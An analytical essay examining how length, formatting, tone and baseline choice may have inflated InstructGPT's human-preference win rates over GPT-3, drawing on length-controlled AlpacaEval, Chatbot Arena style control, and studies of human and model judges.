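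Hu and colleagues then wrote a prompt that asked for detailed, relevant and logical answers. It raised GPT-4's win rate against its own ordinary answers from 50.0% to 70.2%, and GPT-3.5's win rate against the same opponent from 15.5% to 29.9%. Both gains are about 0.85 in log-odds, and two other models gained about 0.9. The 0.85 figure almost exactly matches the apparent effect of OpenAI's few-shot prefix on GPT-3, but the judges differ, so the match is a coincidence. The gains still show how much an instruction about the form of an answer can move a win rate when the model stays the same.

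The weak point of this work is that it measures information by unpredictability, and a page of random digits is highly unpredictable but tells the reader nothing. Still, a simpler test also found that model judges can recognize padding. *Judging the Judges* (2026) gave five models pairs in which the longer answer was either mostly filler or more complete. All five could recognize completeness. Claude did so with 96% accuracy, and it slightly favored the shorter answer when the extra text was filler.

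*Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) provides the closest equivalent for people. It used a language model to rewrite answers so that one of five features (length, lists, jargon, flattery or vagueness) became stronger while the rest stayed much the same. Three people judged each of 100 pairs per feature. On average, an answer with more of a feature was slightly less likely to win people's votes (correlation −0.12). For reward models, the correlation was +0.36.

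One of their examples shows how hard it is to add words without adding content. The short answer states that regular exercise strengthens the heart and muscles and reduces stress. The wordy version uses several times as many words to make these points, but it also specifies at least 30 minutes a day and mentions a stress hormone, details a reader could reasonably want.

Lists were an exception to the general pattern. The reward models that Bharadwaj and colleagues tested preferred the version with a list 89.5% of the time, and people liked lists about as much. People were almost evenly split on flattery, while language models acting as judges chose the flattering version about 75% to 85% of the time.

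### Experienced lawyers and longer memos

Experts can also be strongly drawn to longer answers. *JudgmentBench* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) had 51 practicing lawyers, with a median of ten years' experience, compare legal work that Claude Opus 4.6 had been instructed to write at an excellent, good or intermediate level. The lawyers preferred the higher level 66.9% of the time. But the higher-level output was also longer in 99.3% of the pairs, so a judge who always chose the longer answer would have picked the higher level much more often than the lawyers did.

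To test how much length mattered, Yang and colleagues brought back 12 of the lawyers and reversed the difference in length for 300 pairs they had already judged. The researchers kept the excellent output and had the model write a new version of the weaker one. If the excellent output had 1,000 words and the weaker one 600, the new version had to be about 1,400 words. The lawyers had originally preferred the excellent output 70.3% of the time, but with the lengths reversed they preferred it 43.7% of the time.

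Suppose that length helps the longer output as much as it hurts the shorter one, and that nothing else changes. If L is the effect of length in percentage points and Q is everything else, then

50 + Q + L = 70.3
50 + Q − L = 43.7

This gives L = 13.3 and Q = 7.0, so length accounts for about 66% of the excellent output's original advantage of 20.3 points. With only 12 lawyers, the estimate is imprecise, and the 95% interval for length's share is about 44% to 94%.

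The second assumption is doubtful, as Yang and colleagues acknowledge. A model that has to write another 800 words may add useful analysis, and a lawyer may rightly prefer a memo that covers more issues. The new version could therefore have won partly because its content was better. In the original comparisons, the lawyers were about as likely to prefer the higher-quality output when it was slightly longer (64.0%) as when it was much longer (65.7%). They may have responded mainly to which output was longer rather than to the size of the difference.

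### Which findings apply to OpenAI's labelers

OpenAI told its labelers to mark down "overly long or rambling answers", the opposite of Wu and Aji's request that crowd workers consider the level of detail. We therefore can't simply assume that OpenAI's labelers shared the crowd workers' preference for a long false answer over a short correct one. The labelers also had more training and feedback than people doing a few tasks on Mechanical Turk, and they noticed made-up information when a request included a text to check against.

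The working conditions of OpenAI's labelers more closely resembled those of *PRIMEAPE*'s annotators, who also worked in a small team with a lead who gave them feedback. Those annotators still chose the longer answer 60.2% of the time. OpenAI's warning about overly long answers would have helped against obvious rambling, but not when a labeler saw a long answer as thorough. It also wouldn't have countered the tendency to believe longer or more confident answers, which would matter most for general-knowledge questions, where labelers had no supplied text to check.

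The results for model judges don't apply to the labelers, but the results for reward models may help explain InstructGPT's style. If OpenAI's reward model exaggerated mild human preferences, as the models in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* did, training against it would have given InstructGPT more of some features than labelers wanted, which could have lost it votes. Layout probably mattered less than it does for later chatbots, since the sock and pumpkin answers are plain paragraphs and GPT-3's lettered exam options were also a list.

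If labelers prefer longer outputs, that would favor InstructGPT only where its outputs were longer than GPT-3's. They were longer in the sock and pumpkin examples, but GPT-3 often kept writing after it had answered, so GPT-3's outputs may have been longer in many other comparisons.

A 60.2% preference for the longer answer is about 0.4 in log-odds. If InstructGPT's output was longer in 70% of comparisons, this preference would raise its log-odds of winning by 0.4 in those comparisons and lower them by 0.4 in the other 30%, for an average gain of less than 0.2. If its output was longer in 30% of comparisons, the average would be a loss of the same size. The lawyers' stronger preference, about 0.55 in log-odds under the same assumptions as before, would make the average gain or loss about 0.2. These rough estimates count all of the preference for length as bias, although judges would have had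 good reason to prefer some of the longer answers.

The balance could differ for prompted GPT-3. The examples in its prefix may have brought its answers closer to InstructGPT's in length and tone, leaving less difference in style for labelers to reward. But more of its comparisons with InstructGPT were between two real answers, where a small difference in style is more likely to decide the labeler's choice.

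## Can length and style be subtracted from a win rate?

OpenAI dealt with this problem in two projects on training models to write summaries before it released InstructGPT. Long Ouyang, Jeff Wu and Ryan Lowe worked on both projects and later on InstructGPT, so the team knew that a model could win comparisons by writing more.

### OpenAI's two earlier corrections

For *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues trained versions of GPT-3 to summarize Reddit posts. Labelers compared the models' summaries with the posters' own. To limit the influence of length, the researchers kept only posts whose human summaries had 24 to 48 tokens. The RLHF models still learned to write longer summaries than people did, because labelers tended to prefer longer ones.

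Stiennon and colleagues called length a confound and estimated what the labelers would have chosen if the summaries had been equally long. They fitted a logistic regression that predicted the labelers' choices from the identities of the two writers and the logarithm of the ratio of the summaries' lengths. They then set that logarithm to zero, its value when the lengths are equal. This lowered the estimated preference for their largest RLHF model over the human summaries by about 5 percentage points, to roughly 65%.

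In log-odds, the lead fell from about 0.85 to 0.62, so length accounted for roughly a quarter of it. Length explained about a third of the RLHF model's advantage over a model of the same size trained only on example summaries. But the RLHF model did better than that model at every summary length, which is good evidence that most of the improvement was real.

In the second project, *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback* (2021), Wu, Ouyang and colleagues changed the labelers' instructions instead. Their models summarized whole novels by summarizing short passages and then summarizing the summaries. When comparing a 100-token summary with a 200-token one, for example, labelers were to imagine that the writers had budgets of 100 and 200 tokens, and to choose the summary that used its budget better. With this instruction, length had no significant effect on the labelers' judgments,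 so the researchers did not correct for it statistically.

The labelers followed the same instruction when they produced the training data, so training did less to push the models toward the longest summary allowed. A regression done after the evaluation can adjust a wordy model's score, but it doesn't make the model's summaries less wordy.

The instruction to judge each response against its own length budget would work less well for customers' requests than for summaries. A summary has to compress a source, so labelers can reasonably ask how well it uses 200 tokens. If a customer asks for the capital of France, the main problem with a 200-token reply is its length, and a labeler following the instruction would overlook that.

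Ouyang and colleagues seem to have used neither method in the InstructGPT study. They report the lengths of the test prompts, but they don't report a length-controlled win rate or compare the lengths of InstructGPT's and GPT-3's answers. Their instruction to mark down rambling answers discourages excess but doesn't explain how to compare a good short answer with a good long one.

### How the subtraction works

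The method of Stiennon and colleagues adds one term to the Bradley-Terry model:

log-odds that A beats B = s(A) − s(B) + γ × (length of A's output − length of B's output)

The coefficient γ measures how strongly judges' choices follow length, and the regression estimates it together with the models' strengths. Researchers can measure the length difference in tokens, as a ratio or in some other way, and add similar terms for headings, lists or tone. Setting the length difference to zero leaves s(A) − s(B), which converts back into a win rate.

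For example, suppose labelers compare models A and B 1,000 times. A's output is longer in 800 comparisons, and A wins 600 of those (75%). Its output is shorter in the other 200, and it wins 100 of those (50%). A's raw win rate is 70%. Count the length difference as +1 when A's output is longer and −1 when it is shorter, and write s for A's advantage in strength. Then

s + γ = ln(0.75/0.25) = 1.10
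s − γ = ln(0.50/0.50) = 0

Both s and γ are 0.55. If the outputs were equally long, A would win 63% of the time instead of 70%, so length accounts for 7 of the 20 points by which A's raw win rate exceeds 50%.

The result depends heavily on the 200 comparisons in which A wrote less. Without them, there would be only one equation for two unknowns. The calculation also assumes that the requests on which A wrote less were otherwise similar to the rest. If A gave short outputs mainly on requests it couldn't answer well, it would have lost many of those comparisons at any length, and the estimate of γ would be too large.

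### Length-controlled AlpacaEval

AlpacaEval made the method widely known. It uses a language model to compare each model's answers to 805 requests with those of a fixed opponent. Its creators originally did not correct for length because they had found that people had biases similar to the language model's. Once AlpacaEval became a public leaderboard, however, developers could raise their scores by making their models wordier.

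Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024), in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, corrected for this with a regression that has three terms:

log-odds of a win = (difference in strength) + φ × tanh(d) + (difference in sensitivity to difficulty) × (difficulty of the request)

Here d is the difference in length between the model's answer and the opponent's, measured in standard deviations. Tanh rises to 0.76 at one standard deviation but only to 0.96 at two, so the first few hundred extra words have more effect than the next few hundred. The third term allows for requests that suit one model better than the other. To get a length-controlled win rate, Dubois and colleagues drop the middle term, calculate the chance of a win on each request, and average over all 805.

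They tested the correction by asking models to answer either as concisely as possible or in as much detail as possible. The table shows win rates in percent against GPT-4 Preview's standard answers, so GPT-4 Preview scores exactly 50 with its standard prompt.

| Model | Concise: raw | Concise: controlled | Standard: raw | Standard: controlled | Detailed: raw | Detailed: controlled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
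| GPT-4 Preview | 22.9 | 41.9 | 50.0 | 50.0 | 64.3 | 51.6 |
| GPT-4 (June 2023) | 9.4 | 21.6 | 15.8 | 30.2 | 23.2 | 33.8 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 13.7 | 23.0 | 18.3 | 23.7 | 24.6 | 23.2 |
| Claude 2.1 | 9.2 | 18.2 | 15.7 | 25.3 | 24.4 | 30.3 |

Measured in log-odds, the correction removed about 90% of the gain GPT-4 Preview got from being asked for detail, but only a little over half of Claude 2.1's. From win rates alone, we can't tell whether Claude's remaining gain is bias that the regression missed or whether its detailed answers were better.

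The June 2023 version of GPT-4 rose 20 places on the leaderboard after the correction. Its answers were a little over half as long as GPT-4 Preview's. The biggest losses were among open models trained with RLHF. One of these, Contextual-KTO-Mistral-PairRM, dropped eight places as its win rate fell from 33.2% to 29.7%. Dubois and colleagues point out that one would expect this if developers had been exploiting the judge's preference for length.

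The correction also brought AlpacaEval's ranking closer to Chatbot Arena's, which is based on human votes. Across 38 models, the rank correlation rose from 0.94 to 0.98, although the increase could be due to chance (p = 0.07).

The closer match with Arena's rankings is weaker support for length control than it looks. Those rankings did not adjust for length at the time, so they included any preference voters had for long answers. The closer match therefore suggests that GPT-4 favored long answers more than people did, and that the correction brought this preference down to roughly the human level. Subtracting length from the choices of InstructGPT's human judges is a bigger step, because it overrides human preferences instead of trying to reproduce them.

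### Style control on Chatbot Arena

In August 2024, LMSYS, the research group that ran Chatbot Arena, adjusted its ranking for length and style. The ranking had put GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, above Claude models that many users thought were better. LMSYS's *Does style matter?* describes a regression that includes the answer's length in tokens and the numbers of headers, bold passages and lists.

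LMSYS measures each feature as a relative difference:

(A's count − B's count) / (A's count + B's count)

Answers of 500 and 520 tokens differ by 0.02 on this measure, while answers of 20 and 40 tokens differ by 0.33. LMSYS then normalizes the features so that their coefficients can be compared. *Does Sentiment Matter Too?* (Chen, Chiang and colleagues, April 2025) added the number of emojis and the tone of the answer. A language model sorted tone into five categories, from very negative to very positive. The table shows the coefficients from these analyses.

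| Feature | Length only (2024) | Formatting only (2024) | All four features (2024) | With tone and emojis (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length | 0.267 | – | 0.249 | 0.238 |
| Lists | – | 0.111 | 0.031 | 0.020 |
| Headers | – | 0.044 | 0.024 | 0.029 |
| Bold text | – | 0.056 | 0.019 | 0.014 |

The length coefficient of 0.238 is the change in the log-odds of winning for one normalized unit of relative length. If LMSYS normalized in the usual way, by dividing by the standard deviation, an answer one standard deviation longer would win 56% of the time against an equally strong opponent, and an answer two standard deviations longer would win 62% of the time.

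The coefficient for lists fell from 0.111 to 0.031 once the regression included length. Most of the apparent appeal of lists arose because answers with lists tend to be longer. The length coefficient could have a similar problem. If longer answers tend to be more complete, and the regression has no measure of completeness, the length coefficient will include some of the value of completeness. LMSYS acknowledges this and gives the example of a step-by-step explanation, which can make the answer to a reasoning question both longer and better.

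With all four features included, Grok-2-mini fell from sixth place to 18th and GPT-4o-mini from sixth to 11th. Claude 3.5 Sonnet rose from sixth to fourth and Claude 3 Opus from 16th to 10th. A version of ChatGPT stayed first. So style changed the order considerably in the middle of the table, where the models were close in strength.

The 2025 analysis changed the rankings again. Grok-3 and an experimental version of Llama 4 Maverick, both known for their expressive style, fell, while the plainer Claude 3.7 rose. The first correction had evidently missed some features that mattered to voters, and the second probably missed others. Neither measures how confident an answer sounds, for example.

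The coefficients for tone were small, at +0.029 for very positive answers, −0.026 for neutral ones and −0.043 for negative ones. Emojis had almost no effect. Tone appears to matter much more in the raw votes, where very positive answers beat neutral ones 64% of the time. But the raw votes aren't adjusted for which models wrote the answers. If the stronger models also wrote more positive answers, some of that advantage is due to their strength.

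Very negative answers beat neutral ones 54% of the time and mildly negative ones 65% of the time. Chen and colleagues suspect that many of these users had asked the model to make fun of them. If so, those users wanted a harsh reply, and a regression that treats tone only as style would subtract part of the credit the model earned for doing what they asked.

### Loading time, and Arena's practice in 2026

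Scale AI, which had supplied some of OpenAI's labelers, built a similar leaderboard. Its *SEAL Showdown Technical Report* (2025) describes a chat application that occasionally shows users two models' replies mid-conversation and asks which they prefer. A reply 2,000 tokens longer than the other won 67% of the time, and one 2,000 tokens shorter won 20% of the time. The remaining 13% or so were presumably ties.

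Scale AI corrects for length, formatting and loading time. The length correction alone moved Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, a wordy model, from first place to fourth. The formatting correction alone moved OpenAI's o3 from ninth to fifth. o3 had been losing votes partly because Scale AI got the model's answers through OpenAI's API, which often returned them as plain text.

Correcting for loading time is more troubling, because some of the slower models were doing more work. Users tended to prefer replies that took longer to load, and Scale AI suggests they may have taken the wait as a sign of careful thought. But "thinking" versions of Claude do reason at length before they reply, and they beat the ordinary versions on harder prompts. When Scale AI corrected for loading time alone, the thinking version of Claude Opus 4.1 dropped from second place to seventh. If it won some votes by reasoning better,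 which takes time, the correction removed part of what the leaderboard was supposed to measure.

Arena, the company that now runs Chatbot Arena, still uses style control in 2026, though not on every leaderboard. Arena's *FAQ* explains that style control adds features to the Bradley-Terry model, and the company published the code under its earlier name, LMArena. According to Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog*, it switched its web search leaderboard back to the ordinary Bradley-Terry model in August 2025, after noticing that style affected votes on search answers differently from votes on ordinary chat. A style coefficient estimated on one kind of task may therefore not hold for another.

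In May 2026, Arena began counting votes on pairs of answers that it had inserted into ordinary chats. In these votes, people favored the answer on the left, and they favored models from the same company as the model that had written the earlier part of the chat. Arena added a term to the regression for each bias, using the same mathematics as for length. Correcting for position is much easier to defend than correcting for length or style, because being on the left doesn't make an answer more useful, whereas people often need a longer answer or a list.

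### When two models rarely write the same amount

To estimate the win rate at equal lengths, researchers need some comparisons between responses of similar length, a requirement statisticians call positivity or overlap. Without such comparisons, very different explanations can fit the same votes.

Suppose model A's outputs are always four times as long as model B's, and A wins 80% of the time. An 80% win rate is 1.39 in log-odds, which is also the natural logarithm of 4. A may be stronger by 1.39 log-odds, with length having no effect. Or the two models may be equally strong, with the log-odds of a win always equal to the logarithm of the length ratio. Both explanations fit the results perfectly, but the first gives a length-controlled win rate of 80% and the second gives 50%. More votes on the same kinds of outputs would not show which explanation is right.

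Arena partly avoids the problem by estimating a single length coefficient from the votes on all its models. When two models rarely write similar amounts, the correction relies on votes on other pairs. This assumes that an extra hundred words has the same effect whichever model writes them. Dubois and colleagues avoid that assumption by estimating a separate coefficient for each model, but their correction depends more on the overlap in length between each model and the baseline.

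Stiennon and colleagues found that the effect of length can vary a lot with the source of the summary. Labelers scored summaries of news articles from 1 to 7. Each extra 100 characters was associated with a score 1.28 points higher for summaries from their 1.3-billion-parameter RLHF model, but only 0.14 points higher for human-written summaries. The human summaries were nearly twice as long on average, so there may have been less left for extra text to add.

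Extending such a slope far beyond the lengths it was estimated from gives implausible results. The small RLHF model's summaries averaged 166 characters and scored 4.86 out of 7. Those of T5, a model trained on news summaries, averaged 316 characters and scored 5.92. If the small model's score kept rising by 1.28 points per 100 characters, it would reach 6.8 at T5's length, well above T5 and above the 6.5 that the same method gives for its own 6.7-billion-parameter version. Stiennon and colleagues made no such claim. The small model's summary lengths had a standard deviation of only 30 characters, so it almost never wrote a summary as long as T5's average.

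### When failures come in one length

Dubois and colleagues found another weakness by trying to game their own method. They cut GPT-4's answers to a few characters, except where an answer was much better than the opponent's and about the same length. The edited answers had a raw win rate of 3.7%. Because nearly all the losing answers were very short and the winning ones weren't, a simple version of the regression attributed the losses to length and estimated a 25.9% win rate at equal lengths.

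They reduced this to 12.2% by penalizing large length coefficients, so that the regression attributes poor results to length only when the model's weakness doesn't fully explain them. This barely changed the scores of honest models. But 12.2% is still more than three times the raw win rate.

GPT-3 could have benefited from the same error without anyone trying to cheat. When it failed to answer a request, it often kept writing, as when it continued the news story about unemployment. If its failures were mostly longer than InstructGPT's answers and its successes were about the same length, a regression would count the labelers' dislike of non-answers as a dislike of length. Setting the lengths equal would then raise GPT-3's score, even though shortening its failures would not make them more helpful.

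Part of that improvement would be fair, because a stopping rule could have removed the extra text where GPT-3 gave a good answer and then ran on into new questions. But the regression can't separate these cases from those in which GPT-3 never answered. To correct the InstructGPT comparison, a researcher would do better to first sort GPT-3's outputs into answers and non-answers, then estimate the effect of length only among the answers.

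### When longer outputs are better for good reasons

In the news experiment, labelers gave a higher score to the first three sentences of an article (6.23) than to the human-written summary that came with it (5.54). The opening sentences were about 50% longer. Stiennon and colleagues used a regression to predict what the opening sentences would score at the length of the human summaries and got 5.68, so the correction removed about 80% of the difference.

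The researchers also checked why labelers preferred an article's opening sentences to the human summary. In 20 of the 143 comparisons, labelers scored the opening sentences at least three points higher. In 13 of those 20, the human summary left out one of the article's main points, and in 10 it contained information that wasn't in the article; some summaries had both faults. The researchers concluded that the labelers' choices were reasonable.

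A summary that omits a main point is usually shorter than one that includes it, so removing the effect of length also removes some of the penalty for the omission. The labelers therefore had good reasons for at least some of the preference that the regression attributed to length.

Another result from the same project shows how common this is. Stiennon and colleagues asked labelers to improve existing summaries, then had different labelers choose between the originals and the edited versions without knowing which was which. The second group preferred the edited version 88.6% of the time when it was longer than the original, 76.2% when it was shorter, and 85.6% overall, which implies that about three-quarters of the edits made the summary longer.

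The edits that shortened a summary also won about three-quarters of the time, so the labelers were not simply choosing the longer text. A regression on these comparisons would still find a strong association between length and winning, but much of it would reflect the editors' skill.

### Is style part of helpfulness?

People disagree about what to subtract, which makes the statistical problems harder to handle. LMSYS admits that what counts as a confounder is partly a matter of interpretation. Dubois and colleagues more precisely call length an undesirable "mediator", meaning a step on the path from cause to effect. In the InstructGPT study, for example, training on human feedback might have led the model to write fuller answers, which labelers preferred. Part of the training's effect on the win rate would then come through length.

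Controlling for a mediator such as length changes what a win rate measures. A length-controlled win rate estimates how often labelers would have preferred InstructGPT's outputs if both models had written the same amount, which they don't do in actual use. Dubois and colleagues list this among the limitations of their method.

The main argument for subtracting style is that it can sway people who vote on answers without having to use them. Sean Goedecke argues on his blog that polished padding can fool people who ask a question just to compare two answers, while someone trying to fix a program will end up using whichever model gets the job done fastest. He thinks this is usually the least polished one. OpenAI's labelers were like the people who only compare answers, since they never had to use them.

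Style is also easy to manipulate. A single instruction to give more detail raised GPT-4 Preview's raw win rate on AlpacaEval from 50.0% to 64.3%. Months of training might likewise have raised a model's win rate by changing its style, and a customer choosing between models would want to know whether that happened.

The form of an answer is often part of what the person asked for. If a customer asks for five ideas for regaining enthusiasm for a career, and InstructGPT writes a numbered list while GPT-3 writes a rambling paragraph, only the list follows the instruction. A regression with a term for lists would still attribute some of InstructGPT's win to formatting and subtract it.

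A reader can also need structure without asking for it. Someone cooking from a recipe will find numbered steps easier to follow than a paragraph with the same content. Much of what GPT-3 learned from the labelers' example answers was probably form, such as where to start, how much to explain and when to stop. This improves the answers for a customer who types a plain request, so a correction that removes everything associated with length and layout would understate the benefit of the training.

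The objection from real work is weaker here than for later chatbots. Goedecke compares models that all answer the question but differ in how much they embellish the answer. Plain GPT-3 often didn't answer at all, and people using its output for work would have minded that at least as much as the labelers did. The objection is stronger for prompted GPT-3, whose answers were probably closer to InstructGPT's in substance.

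Observational votes can't show how much of a preference for longer answers is justified. LMSYS has proposed randomized trials in which researchers would deliberately vary the length or formatting of answers. Such a trial would be hard to run fairly with GPT-3 and InstructGPT. Researchers could ask both models for answers of about 100 words, but InstructGPT was better at following explicit constraints, so the instruction would favor it. Cutting the longer output to the length of the shorter one would remove GPT-3's invented extra questions, but it would also remove the end of any InstructGPT answer that was longer because it contained more explanation. Editors could shorten the longer answers by hand without losing content, but this would cost money, and the labelers would then be judging the editors' work as well as the models'.

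## How much of the measured gap could the confounds explain?

Calculating a length-controlled win rate for the original comparison requires the lengths of the models' outputs. Without them, we can still estimate how large an advantage in style InstructGPT would have needed for style to explain its lead. The calculations below use numbers from other studies, so they are only illustrations.

### Borrowing a length coefficient

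The best starting point is InstructGPT's 71% win rate over prompted GPT-3, because the prefix had already removed about half of the lead over plain GPT-3. In log-odds, 71% is 0.90. Chen and colleagues found that each standardized unit of extra length was worth 0.238 in Chatbot Arena votes. Subtracting that gives

log-odds at equal length = 0.90 − 0.238 × (InstructGPT's length advantage in units)

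| InstructGPT's length advantage | Log-odds at equal length | Win rate at equal length |
|---|---|---|
| −1 unit (GPT-3's outputs were longer) | 1.13 | 76% |
| None | 0.90 | 71% |
| 1 unit | 0.66 | 66% |
| 2 units | 0.42 | 60% |
| 3 units | 0.18 | 55% |
| 3.8 units | 0 | 50% |

Length would explain the whole lead only if InstructGPT's length advantage were nearly four units. Given the margin of error on the 71%, the required advantage could be anywhere from 3.0 to 4.6 units.

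Length could cancel the lead only if InstructGPT's outputs were far longer than GPT-3's. Suppose Arena's measure of relative length has a standard deviation of 0.25. An advantage of one unit then means that InstructGPT's outputs were about 1.7 times as long, and two units means three times as long. The 3.8 units needed to cancel the lead would mean more than 30 times as long. The measure can never exceed 1, so if its standard deviation is above 0.27, no difference in length could cancel the lead.

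Formatting adds little to the reduction. If InstructGPT also had a one-unit advantage in headers, lists and bold text, the total reduction would rise from 0.24 to 0.30, and its win rate would be 64%.

OpenAI's earlier work on summaries, which also used paid labelers and early RLHF models, provides a closer check. Correcting for length there reduced the RLHF model's lead by about 0.23, almost the same as one Arena unit. The practicing lawyers' preference for longer memos was stronger, at about 0.55. If OpenAI's labelers had shared that preference and InstructGPT's outputs had always been longer, InstructGPT's win rate at equal length would be just under 60%.

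### Voters in 2025 and labelers in 2021

Arena's coefficient comes mostly from comparisons between chatbots that both tried to answer, where extra text is usually extra explanation. With prompted GPT-3, the extra text may have been another question that the model made up, which labelers had reason to mark down. The same difference in length could therefore have raised a chatbot's win rate in 2025 and lowered GPT-3's in 2021.

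Careless voting also makes the measured preference for length smaller. If careful voters prefer the longer of two equally good answers 60% of the time, and a fifth of all votes are random, the observed preference is 58%. If Arena's anonymous volunteers voted more carelessly than OpenAI's trained labelers, the coefficient understates how strongly a careful judge responds to length.

A single coefficient also leaves out any interaction between length and the other influences on a vote. *Similar Models, Broken Odds* (Bakshi, Bose and colleagues, 2026) found that, in Arena votes from 2025, a difference in strength between two models had less effect on the result when their answers differed a lot in length. Each standard deviation of difference in length reduced the effect by about 8%.

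Arena itself cautions that its analysis is observational, so subtracting 0.238 per unit may remove some quality along with the style.

### Why the effects can't be added

The source of the prompts may account for up to 0.4 in log-odds, and OpenAI's prefix for 0.84. A better prefix with clean stopping might add another 0.3, the tastes of particular labelers 0.2, and one unit of length 0.24. If these earlier estimates could simply be added, they would total 1.98, more than InstructGPT's entire lead of 1.73 over plain GPT-3, and GPT-3 would win 56% of fair comparisons.

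The sum is misleading because several of these changes fix the same problem. Suppose plain GPT-3 leaves half of the InstructGPT prompts unanswered, but only a third of the GPT-3 prompts. Suppose also, as in the earlier invented example, that InstructGPT wins 99% of comparisons when GPT-3 doesn't answer and 71% when it does.

InstructGPT's win rate would be 85% on its own customers' prompts and 80% on GPT-3 prompts, so changing the prompts would lower its log-odds of winning by 0.33. A prefix that gets GPT-3 to answer every prompt would lower them by 0.84. If the two effects added up, InstructGPT would win 64% of comparisons with both changes. But it would win 71%, because changing the prompts has no further effect once the prefix gets GPT-3 to answer all of them.

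The effects of the prefix and of style overlap in a similar way. A good set of worked examples shows a base model how long an answer should be, how to lay it out and when to stop. Some of the benefit of OpenAI's prefix may therefore come from better style, and subtracting a further amount for length would count that part twice. A prefix like URIAL, whose examples are carefully styled, would leave even less for a length correction to remove.

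Two effects can also strengthen each other. When GPT-3 doesn't answer, a labeler will reject its output whatever its length, so style hardly matters. In the invented example, removing a one-unit length advantage lowers InstructGPT's win rate by about 3 points against plain GPT-3 but 5 points once GPT-3 answers every prompt.

Measuring these interactions would require testing the changes in combination. OpenAI tested GPT-3 with and without the prefix on InstructGPT prompts, but only without it on GPT-3 prompts. It didn't vary output length in any of these tests.

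It is safer to start from the 71%, which already includes the effect of OpenAI's prefix, and consider only what that prefix left uncorrected.

| Change to the comparison with prompted GPT-3 | Reduction in log-odds | InstructGPT's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Better prefix and clean stopping | 0.15 to 0.3 | 64% to 68% |
| Removing one unit of length advantage | 0.24 | 66% |
| Labelers with different tastes from the training team | 0.1 | 69% |
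| All three at their highest values, with no overlap | 0.64 | 56% |
| All three, with half of the total lost to overlap | 0.32 | 64% |

The table leaves out the source of the prompts because OpenAI's check on GPT-3 prompts didn't include prompted GPT-3. This effect could be as large as 0.4, but much of it probably overlaps with the effect of the prefix. If none of it did, and all the other effects were at their highest values, InstructGPT's win rate would drop to 46%. So the confounds could explain the whole lead over prompted GPT-3, but only if correcting for nearly all of them lowered InstructGPT's win rate. A win rate between the mid-50s and the high 60s is more plausible, or a little higher if prompted GPT-3's outputs were usually longer.

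### The 1.3-billion-parameter model

The direct win rates that Ouyang and colleagues report (85%, 71%, 78% and 79%) are all for the largest InstructGPT. They infer that labelers preferred the 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 from a chart of win rates against the 175-billion-parameter SFT model, where the small InstructGPT did better than GPT-3.

OpenAI may have had the data for a direct comparison, since labelers ranked several models' outputs together for each prompt, but the paper doesn't give a figure.

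Ranking two models by their win rates against a third can go wrong if preferences are intransitive, meaning that A usually beats B, B usually beats C, and C usually beats A. A labeler who ranks all the outputs for a prompt in one list can't produce a cycle on that prompt, but a cycle can still appear in the averages across prompts. If a third of the prompts give the order A, B, C, a third give B, C, A, and a third give C, A, B, then A beats B on two-thirds of the prompts, as does B against C and C against A.

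Comparing two models through a shared opponent can mislead even without a cycle. In an example from Xing (2026), *Attention-Limited Reward Learning*, A is the best of three models, B is second and C is last. Judges easily notice why B is better than C, but the other differences are harder to see. With suitably chosen numbers, A beats B 55% of the time and beats C 55% of the time, while B beats C 73% of the time. Anyone who used C as the baseline would conclude that B is much stronger than A, although A beats B when the two are compared directly.

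Something similar could have happened with the SFT baseline. A labeler can see immediately that GPT-3 hasn't answered a question, but may overlook a factual error in a fluent answer from the small InstructGPT. But GPT-3's failure to answer would be just as obvious in a direct comparison of the two models, so this probably didn't reverse the result.

Xing tested whether a single score per model could account for about 15,000 Arena votes among 32 models. Cyclic patterns, which no set of scores can represent, made up 4.2% of the variation in log-odds. Chance alone would produce about 2.5%, so the excess is statistically significant (p = 0.008) but small. *Cost-Aware Best-LLM Identification using Dueling Feedback* (2026) found that GPT-4 was the clear overall winner among the models it selected from early Arena data, but that those models had no consistent order from best to worst.

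Bakshi and colleagues ran the most direct test, using 1.8 million Arena votes on 129 models. For each pair of models, they predicted the log-odds of a win from results against shared opponents, then compared the prediction with votes on the two models head to head. For unrelated models, the predictions were right on average, with the log-odds from head-to-head votes rising by 0.99 for every 1.0 predicted.

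The predicted win rates were too close to 50% for related models. The corresponding figure was 1.23 for different sizes of the same model and 1.28 for different versions. For example, Llama 3 70B won 64.7% of its direct contests with Llama 3 8B, excluding ties, compared with the 60.3% predicted from their results against other models. Bakshi and colleagues suggest that people comparing near-copies focus on the few details that differ, so they pick the better one more consistently.

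The small InstructGPT and the SFT baseline were both trained on example answers by OpenAI's labelers, so their answers were probably similar in style. If labelers judged this pair more decisively than they judged GPT-3 against the baseline, the small model's win or loss would be exaggerated by perhaps a quarter. This could change which of the small InstructGPT and GPT-3 ranked higher only if their results against the baseline were already close.

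Rankings of closely matched models depend on the baseline. In *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025), Xu, Ruis and colleagues had GPT-4-Turbo compare 20 models on the AlpacaEval requests and ranked the models 20 times, using each one in turn as the baseline. The overall win rates contained no cycles, but only 20% of the models held the same rank every time. Inconsistent judgments on individual requests were most common when the models were about equally good.

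In the InstructGPT study's direct comparisons with the FLAN and T0 models, InstructGPT's lead in log-odds was only about two-thirds of what the results against the SFT baseline predicted. If the same was true of GPT-3 and the 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT, the smaller model still led, but by less than the chart implies. The available evidence therefore supports the direction of that result more than its size.

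### Preferred but less capable

The benchmark scores in the InstructGPT paper help explain what labelers preferred about the small model. The table compares that model with the full-sized GPT-3 when both had worked examples in the prompt.

| Benchmark | 1.3B InstructGPT | 175B GPT-3 |
|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag (choosing a plausible continuation) | 55.9 | 79.1 |
| SQuADv2 (reading comprehension) | 58.3 | 69.8 |
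| DROP (reasoning about a passage) | 23.9 | 35.3 |
| French-to-English translation | 27.7 | 39.9 |
| RTE (judging whether a passage supports a conclusion) | 54.5 | 61.4 |
| TruthfulQA (true and informative answers) | 28.5 | 25.1 |

GPT-3 was far ahead of the small InstructGPT on everything except TruthfulQA, where it was slightly behind. Better knowledge or reading comprehension therefore can't explain why labelers preferred the small model. They probably preferred it because it attempted what the customer had asked for, in a suitable form.

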